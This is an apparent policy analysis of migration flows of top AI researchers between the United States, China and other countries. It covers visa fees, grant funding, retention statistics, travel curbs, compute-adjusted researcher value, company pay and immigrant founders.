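IFP cites estimates that the fees would reduce participation by 23 to 99 percent, a range too wide to be very useful. In its own survey, students said they would be 40 to 80 percent less likely to try to stay. The survey may overstate the effect, since people often don't do what they say in surveys and IFP opposes the fees, but even the low end would be a serious loss.

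The effect on top AI researchers would depend on who pays the fees. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that dozens of universities told DHS they couldn't afford the fees and that passing them on to students would create a "pay-to-play" system. If 60 foreign PhDs a year each used three years of OPT, their university would owe $6 million a year. If employers could cover the cost, the fees would favour frontier labs over start-ups, much as the proposed H-1B charge would. DHS expects universities to recommend only their most promising graduates, but a university short of money might favour those with the richest employers.

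In 2025, DHS was also planning a wider rewrite of OPT, according to the law firm Constangy's *DHS to propose overhaul of OPT program for international students*. Withdrawing the fees therefore might not end the uncertainty.

### Research grants and doctoral places

A student who gets a visa still needs funding for the doctorate. In computer science, the university usually pays a salary and covers tuition, often from the advisor's research grants. Foreign students depend heavily on this money because the National Science Foundation's main graduate fellowship is open only to citizens and permanent residents.

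Cuts to federal grants can therefore reduce the foreign intake without any change in immigration law. Suppose a professor has $450,000 a year in grants, which supports five students at $90,000 each. If a grant worth $180,000 a year ends, the remaining money supports only three. Few professors would dismiss students halfway through a doctorate, so this one would probably find money to keep all five and admit nobody until three had graduated. If one student graduates each year and is normally replaced, the 40 percent cut would mean two years in a row with no new students, while the total fell gradually from five to three.

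AI may suffer less than other sciences because companies also fund university research. But that money tends to go to famous professors and subjects with commercial uses, so a promising student with an unusual idea could still find fewer graduate places.

### The delay between admission and research jobs

If a student who could have started a five-year doctorate in 2026 did not come to the United States, the effects would appear in different statistics at different times.

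| Year | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| 2026 | The student starts a doctorate |
| About 2028 | First paper at NeurIPS |
| 2031 | Doctorate finished, first full-time research job |
| 2034 | OPT ends |
| 2036 | The student enters the five-year stay rate |

Apart from internships, companies would not lose the student's work until about 2031. The loss would appear earlier in the NeurIPS count, which includes doctoral students who publish. The professor would notice at once, since doctoral students do much of the work in a university laboratory.

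Reversing the rules would take just as long to increase the supply of researchers. If the United States became more welcoming in 2029, the first additional doctoral students would finish in about 2034. Some who stayed away in 2026 might come later as postdocs or on an O-1A visa, but by then they would have colleagues, and perhaps families and companies, elsewhere.

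## Whether the growth of AI research abroad is reducing the inflow

A student who turns down an American doctorate may be worried about visas or may have a better offer at home. This distinction matters because a new president could withdraw most of the visa rules but could do little about the quality of laboratories in Beijing.

### What convergence predicts

Suppose a Chinese graduate could earn $300,000 a year in America and $60,000 at home, and would move only for a gain of at least $100,000, because moving means living far from family and risking visa trouble. The gain is $240,000, so the graduate goes. If pay at home rises to $220,000, the gain falls to $80,000 and the graduate stays. Researchers already in America face a similar choice about whether to return, so as pay abroad catches up, fewer researchers should arrive and more should leave. Pay here stands for everything that makes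 a job attractive, including computing power and good colleagues.

Tighter American rules raise the gain a graduate would need to move. If new restrictions push it to $250,000 and the American job offers less than that, the graduate stays even though pay at home hasn't changed. A count of who works where would look the same whether restrictions or better pay at home kept the graduate there, but the two explanations differ in other ways.

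| | If convergence is the main cause | If American rules are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that send fewer people | Those whose laboratories improved most | Those whose citizens face the strictest rules |
| Where the missing students go | Mostly nowhere, they stay at home | Some go to third countries |
| Researchers who already have green cards | More of them go home | Little change |
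| Timing | Gradual | Soon after a rule changes |

China, the largest source of foreign researchers, is the hardest case to interpret because its laboratories have improved enormously and it has also faced the strictest American rules, and either could reduce the inflow.

### China's rise in numbers

By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, researchers of Chinese origin working in China made up 26 percent of the world's top-tier researchers in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Each percentage is the share of top-tier researchers who originate in China multiplied by China's retention rate: 0.46 × 0.57 in 2022 and 0.57 × 0.69 in 2025.

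Multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other divides this 13-point rise between its two causes. The origin share rose by 11 points and retention averaged 63 percent, so about 7 points came from a larger share of researchers originating in China. Retention rose by 12 points and the origin share averaged 51.5 percent, so about 6 points came from a larger share of those researchers working there. The same method gives a rougher split for the previous three years, using MacroPolo's 2019 figures.

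| Percentage points of the world total | 2019–22 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| More researchers originating in China | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| More of them working in China | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Total rise | 16.4 | 13.1 |

Sheehan and Zhuang put China's 2019 retention rate at 37 percent instead of MacroPolo's 34 percent, which would make the two parts of the earlier rise about equal.

Chinese-origin researchers working outside China made up about 19 percent of the world total in 2019, 20 percent in 2022 and 18 percent in 2025. China's rise therefore did little to reduce other countries' share of the total. Most of the additional Chinese-origin researchers were working in China.

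The American share still fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, and Chinese researchers account for only about a quarter of the decline. The estimates below combine Carnegie's totals with the origins that KrASIA and MacroPolo reported for researchers in America in 2022.

| Working in the United States, as a share of the world total | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | 17.6% | 14.4% | −3.2 |
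| American origin | 17.2% | 11.9% | −5.3 |
| Other origins | 11.6% | 7.9% | −3.7 |
| All | 46.4% | 34.2% | −12.2 |

The largest part of the fall came from researchers with first degrees from American universities. Visa rules don't keep American citizens out, and very few of these researchers work in China. Their share fell mainly because the number of researchers elsewhere grew faster. The figures are uncertain because the data on origins come from MacroPolo's original count and the totals from Carnegie's revised one. With the original total of 42 percent, researchers of American origin still account for the largest part of the fall.

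The growth of AI research abroad reduces the inflow only if people who would have come to America decide not to.

### How retention can rise without anyone changing plans

If China's retention rate had stayed at 57 percent, about 6,300 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference would have been Chinese-origin researchers working abroad. The actual figure was about 4,500. The difference of 1,800 is not necessarily the number of researchers that other countries, mostly the United States, lost to convergence and visa rules.

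But the retention rate covers only people who publish at NeurIPS, so it can rise because better laboratories in China help more of the people who would have stayed anyway to publish there. Suppose 40 of every 100 strong Chinese graduates go abroad and 30 of those publish at the conference. The other 60 stay, and at first only 20 of them publish, so the retention rate is 40 percent (20 of 50). Chinese laboratories then improve until 45 of the 60 publish. The retention rate rises to 60 percent (45 of 75), but 40 graduates still go abroad.

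Chinese laboratories have improved. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a Digital Science analysis that found China led the world in AI research and was the strongest foreign collaborator of researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Some of the 1,800 must be people who would once have been left out of the count because they had made their careers in China, but the published figures don't show how many.

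The count may also include people who will leave later. A doctoral student in Beijing with a NeurIPS paper counts towards China's retention rate today but could be a postdoc at Stanford in two years.

### The researchers behind DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston, researchers working with the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier lab. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), they looked up these people's past affiliations in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published their update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which added two more DeepSeek papers.

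| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

These figures support the convergence argument in one important respect. A Chinese student can now join a laboratory close to the frontier without leaving the country, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that such opportunities were quite limited five or ten years ago. However, the share of authors who had never left China did not rise between the two studies, while the share with American experience did. The update lacks affiliations for 85 authors, so the share who never left could range from 41 percent, if none of them had spent their careers in China, to 65 percent, if all of them had.

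The data also have problems. Many Chinese researchers' names are identical in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can easily merge two people into one. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, which doesn't match his well-known career in China. They also list current affiliations with a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. Errors like these would mostly give foreign careers to people who never left, so the true share of home-trained authors may be higher than 55 percent. On the other hand, about a quarter of the people credited on one major paper worked in data annotation, business or compliance, and they were probably less likely than the researchers to have studied abroad.

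Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. Of the nine DeepSeek authors who had spent at least five years in America, only three still had an American affiliation. But the sample nearly guarantees this result, because a Chinese graduate of Stanford who joined Google would not normally be an author on a DeepSeek paper. A retention study has to start with people who were working in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's did, and it found that most had stayed.

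Of the 49 authors with American experience, 31 had spent only one year in the country, possibly on an exchange visit. Even so, the 49 had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors. Returnees can therefore matter a lot to a company like DeepSeek even when only a small fraction of Chinese researchers in America return.

### Returnees and pay

Some well-known researchers have left top American companies for Chinese ones. *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* (Osawa and Victor) reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice president who had spent 17 years at Google and helped lead work on its Gemini models, moved to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and joined Tencent in December 2025. *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026) reports that Yao threw out much of the low-value data that Tencent had been using to train its models and shifted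 the team's attention from public rankings to users.

Returnees can also attract people they know. Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao, left OpenAI for Tencent in 2026 and by September was in charge of its models that handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

Researchers like these fit the convergence argument better than the visa argument. They already had good jobs in America, and Wu had been at Google far too long for a student visa or the H-1B lottery to be the likely reason for leaving. But people also go home for personal reasons, and famous cases don't show how often researchers leave. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers half a year and is mostly about fields other than AI.

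Researchers also leave Chinese companies for American ones. Yao Xingcheng, who led pre-training for Tencent's language models, left in July 2026 to join Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up. *消息称前腾讯混元预训练负责人姚星丞，加入OpenAI前CTO所创AI公司* (杨, 2026) reports that Yao had been earning tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars) a year at Tencent and that Thinking Machines Lab offered clearly more.

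For most senior researchers in China, the more relevant change may be the growing number of good employers at home. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team over the past year and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. A decade ago, someone unhappy at China's best AI laboratory might have looked to California for a comparable job. But the market in China may be narrowing again, since recruiters say fewer Chinese companies are still training their own large general models.

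The evidence about which scientists return is better outside AI. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou. They used papers in leading chemistry, physics and life sciences journals to find ethnically Chinese scientists whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. The number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees came from the United States.

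Comparing the fields is useful because scientists in each were choosing between the same two countries. By 2022, researchers in China contributed to nearly half of the chemistry papers in these journals, while growth in the life sciences was the slowest. If convergence draws people home, its effect should be strongest in chemistry. Between 2003 and 2022, chemists in the top half by citations became about 5 percentage points more likely to return, relative to those in the bottom half, and the change was smaller in the other two fields.

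This is some of the best evidence that better opportunities at home attract good researchers, but the causation may partly run the other way. The paper also found that local scientists' work, as measured by citations, improved by about 8 percent in the year they first collaborated with a returnee and by about 15 percent three years later. Chinese chemistry may therefore be strong partly because good chemists came home. If the same happens in AI, each group of returnees will make China more attractive to the next.

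### Chinese limits on travel

China has also begun to restrict when some AI researchers can leave the country, which could raise its retention rate even if jobs there stop improving. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States. DeepSeek's senior researchers were among the first in the private sector to face tighter controls. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that other companies have since asked top staff to hand over their passports.

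Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval to go abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). According to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), Beijing had already stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta was trying to buy, from leaving the country.

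China's published rules are easier to confirm. Investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, the Chinese government has also been able to ban citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) adds that people who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

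Chinese officials told the state-run Global Times that the new exit-entry rules would not affect ordinary travel (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). But in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says that the authorities can define security offences vaguely and that nobody will know how broad the rules are until the government applies them.

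These restrictions can't explain much of the retention rate in Carnegie's latest count. Researchers submitted papers for the 2025 conference that May, only two months after the reported advice to executives and a year before Bloomberg's report. But a rise in Chinese retention in the next count would be harder to interpret, because some of those who stayed may have wanted to leave.

The limits could also reduce the number of returnees. A Chinese researcher at Google who takes a job in Beijing now has to consider that it may be hard to leave again, even for a conference. The limits also give students a reason to go abroad before they join a sensitive company. Damien Ma, who co-wrote Carnegie's count, told a Chinese-language newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

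Li, a researcher at a Singapore institute quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects famous researchers and founders to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers find it harder to do so. If Li is right, news about star researchers will be a poor guide to the movement of students and engineers, which matters most for the long-run supply.

### South Korea, Europe, India and Singapore

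Comparing other countries helps separate the explanations, because they differ in how advanced their AI research is and how strictly the United States treats their citizens.

South Korea has the second-highest retention rate in the Carnegie Endowment's count, at 77 percent, compared with 89 percent for the United States. KAIST, its leading science university, rose twelve places to become the third-largest producer of top AI talent. *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, from the NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, found that South Korea was one of only two American allies that did not lose more AI researchers than they gained. The United States has no special restrictions on Korean students, so strong laboratories at home seem a better explanation for the high retention rate than visas. Evidence that retention rose as the laboratories improved would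 strengthen this explanation, since a high rate in one year could also reflect language or family ties.

Europe retains only 60 percent of its researchers, although Europeans are far richer on average than people in China and face much less suspicion from American officials. Prosperity alone therefore doesn't seem to keep AI researchers at home, and the convergence argument is stronger if it refers specifically to AI jobs and computing power. Carnegie found that Europe had become a slightly more attractive place to work since 2022, but ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped out of Carnegie's list of top institutions.

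India fits the convergence argument poorly. Its share of the world's top AI researchers fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and Carnegie also reports a fall in the share of Indian talent working in the United States. If better jobs in India explained the fall in the share working in the United States, Indian institutions should have been rising, but none made the top list in either year.

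Recent enrolment figures are even harder to reconcile with convergence. In 2025/26 the number of Indian graduate students in America fell far more than the number of Chinese ones, when the Chinese fall should have been larger if improving research at home were the main cause. Visa problems, cost, and doubts about working after graduation are more plausible reasons for the Indian fall. These totals mostly reflect master's students, though.

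Two Singaporean universities have entered Carnegie's top 20, with the National University of Singapore rising from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Singapore is too small to fill large research groups with its own graduates, so its rise may partly reflect students who would once have chosen America. On the rough estimates above, Chinese-origin researchers working in neither China nor the United States rose from about 2 percent to 3 percent of the world total. Tighter American rules would produce such a shift, but Singapore also spends heavily on research and might have attracted these people anyway.

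### Programmes to recruit researchers

China has been trying to bring scientists home for much longer than it has been a leader in AI. Its best-known programme, Thousand Talents, began in 2008, and a version for younger scientists followed in 2011. Qiming, which press reports describe as a quieter successor to Thousand Talents, offers help with buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan. Cities also compete for scientists. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, lists separate schemes in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

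A bonus of that size could matter a lot to a professor but much less to someone Tencent would pay 20 million yuan a year. These programmes are therefore more likely to affect universities than frontier labs. They may also pay some people who would have returned anyway, so the number of recipients doesn't measure how many researchers a programme brought home. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that America's loss from such returns is less clear-cut than people usually assume.

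China has had much less success attracting foreigners. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without an employer's invitation, and The Straits Times reports that it also offers generous research grants. But in Carnegie's 2025 count, foreign-origin researchers working in China made up only about 1.3 percent of the world total (40.6 minus 39.3). Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9 percent.

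They were therefore only about 3 percent of the researchers working in China, compared with about 65 percent in the United States. Carnegie's 30-to-1 ratio implies that the sample of 10,280 included roughly 50 people of American origin working in China. Some of them may be Chinese citizens who earned their first degree in the United States and then returned home.

The count can't be used to judge the K visa, because the researchers submitted their papers before the visa existed. IANS reported in October 2026 that China was still struggling to attract foreign researchers despite its incentives. Even if a visa is easy to get, foreigners may worry about the language, censorship, or whether time in a Chinese laboratory would hurt their chances of later working in America. Chinese returnees have fewer of these problems, so convergence can bring them home long before it makes China attractive to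 foreigners.

European countries, Britain and Canada have fewer of these disadvantages, and all have tried to recruit scientists from the United States since 2025. The European Union set aside €500 million for 2025–2027. Britain's £54 million Global Talent Fund is meant to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, and Canada announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000. These schemes cover every field. If one in ten of the British and Canadian recruits worked on AI, that would be a little over 100 people, compared with nearly 9,000 top-tier AI researchers in the United States.

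A small scheme can still matter if it attracts a few exceptional researchers, or if it helps a university build a group that students want to join. But governments mostly offer academic posts, and many of the researchers they most want to attract work for companies. A professor's salary and a grant wouldn't give those researchers the computing power available at a frontier lab.

### Weighing opportunity at home against American rules

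The timing suggests that the American restrictions introduced since 2025 are not the main cause of China's higher retention rate, because almost all of them came after researchers had submitted their papers for the 2025 conference. NSDPI also found that retention of AI researchers in the United States had been falling since 2009, although its measure differs from Carnegie's.

Earlier American policy may have had a larger effect. China's retention rate rose fastest between 2019 and 2022, when the Justice Department was investigating scientists with links to China and the government began barring some Chinese graduate students under Proclamation 10043. The pandemic also closed borders in those years. Sheehan and Zhuang found that in late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30 percent of what it had been before the pandemic. Students turned away in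 2020 might not have published at NeurIPS until 2023 or later, so the proclamation could also have raised retention in the second period.

Flynn and colleagues' estimates imply that political tension cut the number of Chinese graduates who trained and stayed in America by about 18 percent. In 2019, 66 percent of Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's count worked outside China. An 18 percent cut would have reduced that share to 54 percent, raising China's retention rate from 34 to 46 percent. The retention rate reached 69 percent in 2025. As a rough estimate, then, tension might explain about 12 points of the 35-point rise, or a third.

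That calculation is rough, because the estimate covers all of science, may attribute some effects of convergence to tension, and not all the researchers abroad were in America. But the effect of tension would have to be nearly three times as large to explain the whole rise. The rest presumably came from a mix of better opportunities, the pandemic, and home-trained researchers who would never have left but have only recently begun to publish at top conferences.

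The author counts can't divide this remainder into people who chose not to come and people who couldn't, because the counts record only where people ended up. A student in Beijing who turned down a place at MIT looks the same in the data as one who was offered a place but couldn't get a visa.

Proclamation 10043 offers a better comparison, since it affects graduates of some Chinese universities much more than graduates of others. Suppose researchers paired universities with equally good students, where the ban covered only one university in each pair. Suppose also that before 2020, 30 percent of AI graduates from both groups went to America for a doctorate, and that five years later the share was 24 percent at the uncovered universities and 15 percent at the covered ones. Graduates of both groups faced the same Chinese job market, so the 9-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of the ban's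 effect.

The 6-point fall at the uncovered universities would still reflect both better jobs in China and a general fear of American hostility. Researchers could separate the two by asking American universities where everyone they admitted chose to go. If admitted students who got a visa increasingly chose Tsinghua over Stanford, and said they did so for the research or the pay, that would be good evidence of convergence. If they chose Toronto or Singapore instead, American policy would be the more likely reason.

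## How American pay, computing power and investment attract researchers

A researcher with offers in two countries compares more than the salaries. The choice can be written as an inequality, in which the researcher moves to the United States if

*P*(US) + *R*(US) − *V* > *P*(home) + *R*(home) + *H*

Here *P* is yearly pay, and *R* is how much pay the researcher would give up for research conditions such as computing power and good colleagues. *V* is the cost and risk of depending on a visa, and *H* is the value of living in one's home country, near family and speaking one's own language.

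### Why the same restriction deters only some researchers

The table applies the inequality to a famous researcher and a new graduate, both from China. The graduate's pay is based on *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The famous researcher's pay in China is 20 million yuan, which ChinaTechNews gives as the top of the market. The other figures are invented.

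In this example, being forced to leave would cost the star $2 million and the graduate $400,000. These figures include interrupted work, moving a family, and missing out on good jobs at home that have since been filled. New rules raise the yearly risk of being forced out from 5 to 35 percent for both.

| Yearly value | Star | New graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in America | $5,000,000 | $350,000 |
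| Pay in China | −$2,800,000 | −$200,000 |
| Better research conditions in America | +$500,000 | +$50,000 |
| Value of being at home | −$400,000 | −$80,000 |
| Gain before visa risk | $2,300,000 | $120,000 |
| Gain with a 5 percent risk | $2,200,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain with a 35 percent risk | $1,600,000 | −$20,000 |

The graduate stays in China once the risk of being forced out of the United States passes 30 percent. The star would come even if certain to be forced out after a year, because one year's gain is larger than the cost of leaving. The star's risk would also be lower, since such well-known researchers can usually get an O-1A visa.

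Graduates also think about what they might earn later. A 5 percent chance of eventually making an extra $2 million a year is worth $100,000 a year on average, which would be enough to change this graduate's mind. But the graduate has to stay long enough to benefit. With a 35 percent risk of leaving each year, only about 12 percent of graduates would still be in the country after five years (0.65^5 ≈ 0.12), and the chance would be worth about $12,000 a year.

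### Why computing power makes a researcher worth more

American companies can pay so much partly because they have so much computing power. If a researcher finds a way to make training 5 percent cheaper, the company saves $5 million on a $100 million training run but only $500,000 on a $10 million run.

Economists describe this with a production function:

*Y* = *A* · *K*^*a* · *L*^(1 − *a*)

*Y* is research output, *K* is compute, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is overall efficiency. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on compute. The marginal product of a researcher is the extra output from adding one more, which is the derivative with respect to *L*:

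(1 − *a*) · *A* · (*K*/*L*)^*a*

The value of an extra researcher rises with *K*/*L*, the compute available per researcher. If *a* is 0.5, ten times as much compute per researcher multiplies that value by about 3.2 (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2).

This assumes that the two laboratories are equally efficient and their researchers equally able. The difference affects pay only if companies also compete for researchers. Otherwise, they could keep the extra value.

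The exponent of 0.5 is a convenient choice that others have also made. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competition between AI companies, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. But spending data suggest a higher value. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that if a company minimises its costs, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. This is because the company shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of progress.

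According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, so compute made up 75 percent of the total. At Z.ai, another Chinese company, the share was 72 percent in the first half of the year. If these shares are used as the exponents on compute, ten times the compute per researcher makes an extra researcher more than five times as valuable. The true exponents may be higher, because the staff costs include people who don't do research.

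### How far compute can replace researchers

The production function above also assumes that the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and researchers is exactly 1. This means that if researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies use about 10 percent more compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 2, they would use about 20 percent more.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the staff numbers, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means that compute can replace researchers fairly easily.

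Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of a company's largest models. Each of those experiments had come to require more compute as models grew. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in combination.

The two estimates have very different implications for pay. The table compares an American laboratory that spends equally on compute and researchers with a foreign one with a tenth of the compute per researcher. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, as a possible guide to AI.

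| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Value of an extra researcher at the American laboratory, relative to the foreign one |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, all compute | 2.58 | 1.4 times |
| The production function above | 1 | 3.2 times |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | 7.7 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | About 0 | No upper limit |

Having a lot of compute makes researchers much more valuable only if compute can't easily do their work. In that case, a laboratory short of compute gains almost nothing from another researcher, who would have no experiments to run.

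Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90 percent of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. They call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. Among other things, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

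AI may change how strongly these advantages attract researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. As long as AI is mainly a tool, more compute should make good researchers more valuable. But an AI system that could do a researcher's whole job would compete with researchers for work, and companies with the most compute could run the most copies of it. New graduates might be affected first, since much of their work is running experiments that other people designed.

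### The gap in investment and computing power

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to companies in China, according to Stanford HAI. This ratio overstates the gap because it leaves out Chinese state funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $7.7 billion a year, and adding it to China's private total would lower the ratio to about 14. State investment was probably higher in recent years, so the true ratio may be lower, but even adding the whole $184 billion would leave China's 2025 total well below the American one.

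These figures also exclude what large companies spend from their own revenue, where the gap is smaller. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮, 2026) reports that the world's four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026, or about $44 billion per company per quarter. Tencent recently spent 52.8 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in a quarter, so the American companies plan to spend five to six times as much each, on average.

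The gap in computing power is similarly large. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses newer Epoch AI data on chip ownership to put China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. China will struggle to close the gap using chips it makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

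China also has more top-tier researchers than the United States, so it has even less computing power per researcher. The United States has five times the computing power and about 0.84 times as many researchers, which gives it roughly six times as much computing power per researcher. That would make an extra researcher 2.4 times as valuable in the United States as in China with an exponent of 0.5, and about 3.8 times with an exponent of 0.75. But companies use much of this computing power to serve customers, and professors get very little of it, so the national totals may hardly matter to a professor choosing between Berkeley and Peking University.

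Differences in compute spending can be larger between companies than between countries. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic has since spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### What the companies pay

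In July 2025, reports spread that Meta was offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new Superintelligence Lab. 宁 recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and that Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann called such sums cheap compared with the value the researchers create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Altman and Mann were competing with Meta for staff, and Meta had reason to play the sums down, so the size of the offers is uncertain.

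Company accounts are better evidence. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025, who received £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. The average was £2.3 million, about twice the previous year's figure. In the United States, Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Both figures are averages, which a few very large pay packages can raise far above what most people earn. OpenAI's London office also employs salespeople and policy staff, and the researchers are the best paid.

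About two-thirds of the London packages came as shares, which employees can't sell on a stock exchange while the company is private. They usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from staff. Options also have no certain value until an outside buyer pays for them. An employee who receives £800,000 in cash and £1.5 million in shares has a package worth £2.3 million on paper, but it falls to £1.55 million if the company's valuation halves before the next sale.

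Large companies also buy start-ups mainly to get their researchers. Sometimes the buyer hires only the founders and the best researchers, licenses the technology, and leaves the rest of the company behind. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion in such a deal with Windsurf, a coding start-up. 宁 warns that ordinary employees' options can become worthless in these deals. Foreign employees may also depend on what is left of the company for their visas.

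宁 argues that the highest pay reflects what a company fears losing to a rival more than what the researcher produces. If so, that pay depends on which skills are currently scarce. Someone who earns millions for knowing how to run very large training jobs could earn much less once many others know how, even if they are still just as good at it.

### Immigrant founders

Founding a company offers the largest rewards, and many of America's most valuable start-ups have immigrant founders. Anderson (2026) counted them in *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies*, a study for the National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP), a research organisation that favours more open immigration. Of the 775 private American companies worth at least $1 billion in April 2026, 455 (59 percent) had at least one immigrant founder. The share in 2018 was 55 percent (50 of 91).

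Anderson took the companies from a list by CB Insights, a data firm, and traced the founders through interviews, company websites and public profiles. A company counts if any founder was born abroad, including those who came to America as small children. The list covers every industry, including the yogurt maker Chobani, but an older study found a similar share among AI companies. In *Most of America’s “Most Promising” AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot (2020) found that 66 percent of the 50 start-ups on a 2019 Forbes list had at least one immigrant founder.

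Counting companies with at least one immigrant founder makes the immigrant share look larger than counting individual founders does. If 26 percent of founders were immigrants and every company had three founders chosen at random, about 60 percent of companies would have at least one immigrant founder. A chart in NBER's *Mixed Immigrant-Native Founding Teams Excel* (2026) shows that immigrants made up no more than 30 percent of founders of new American companies in any year from 2000 to 2021. But mixed teams can't explain all of Anderson's result, because he found that 55 percent of the immigrant-founded companies had no American-born founder. Those roughly 250 companies were 32 percent of the whole list.

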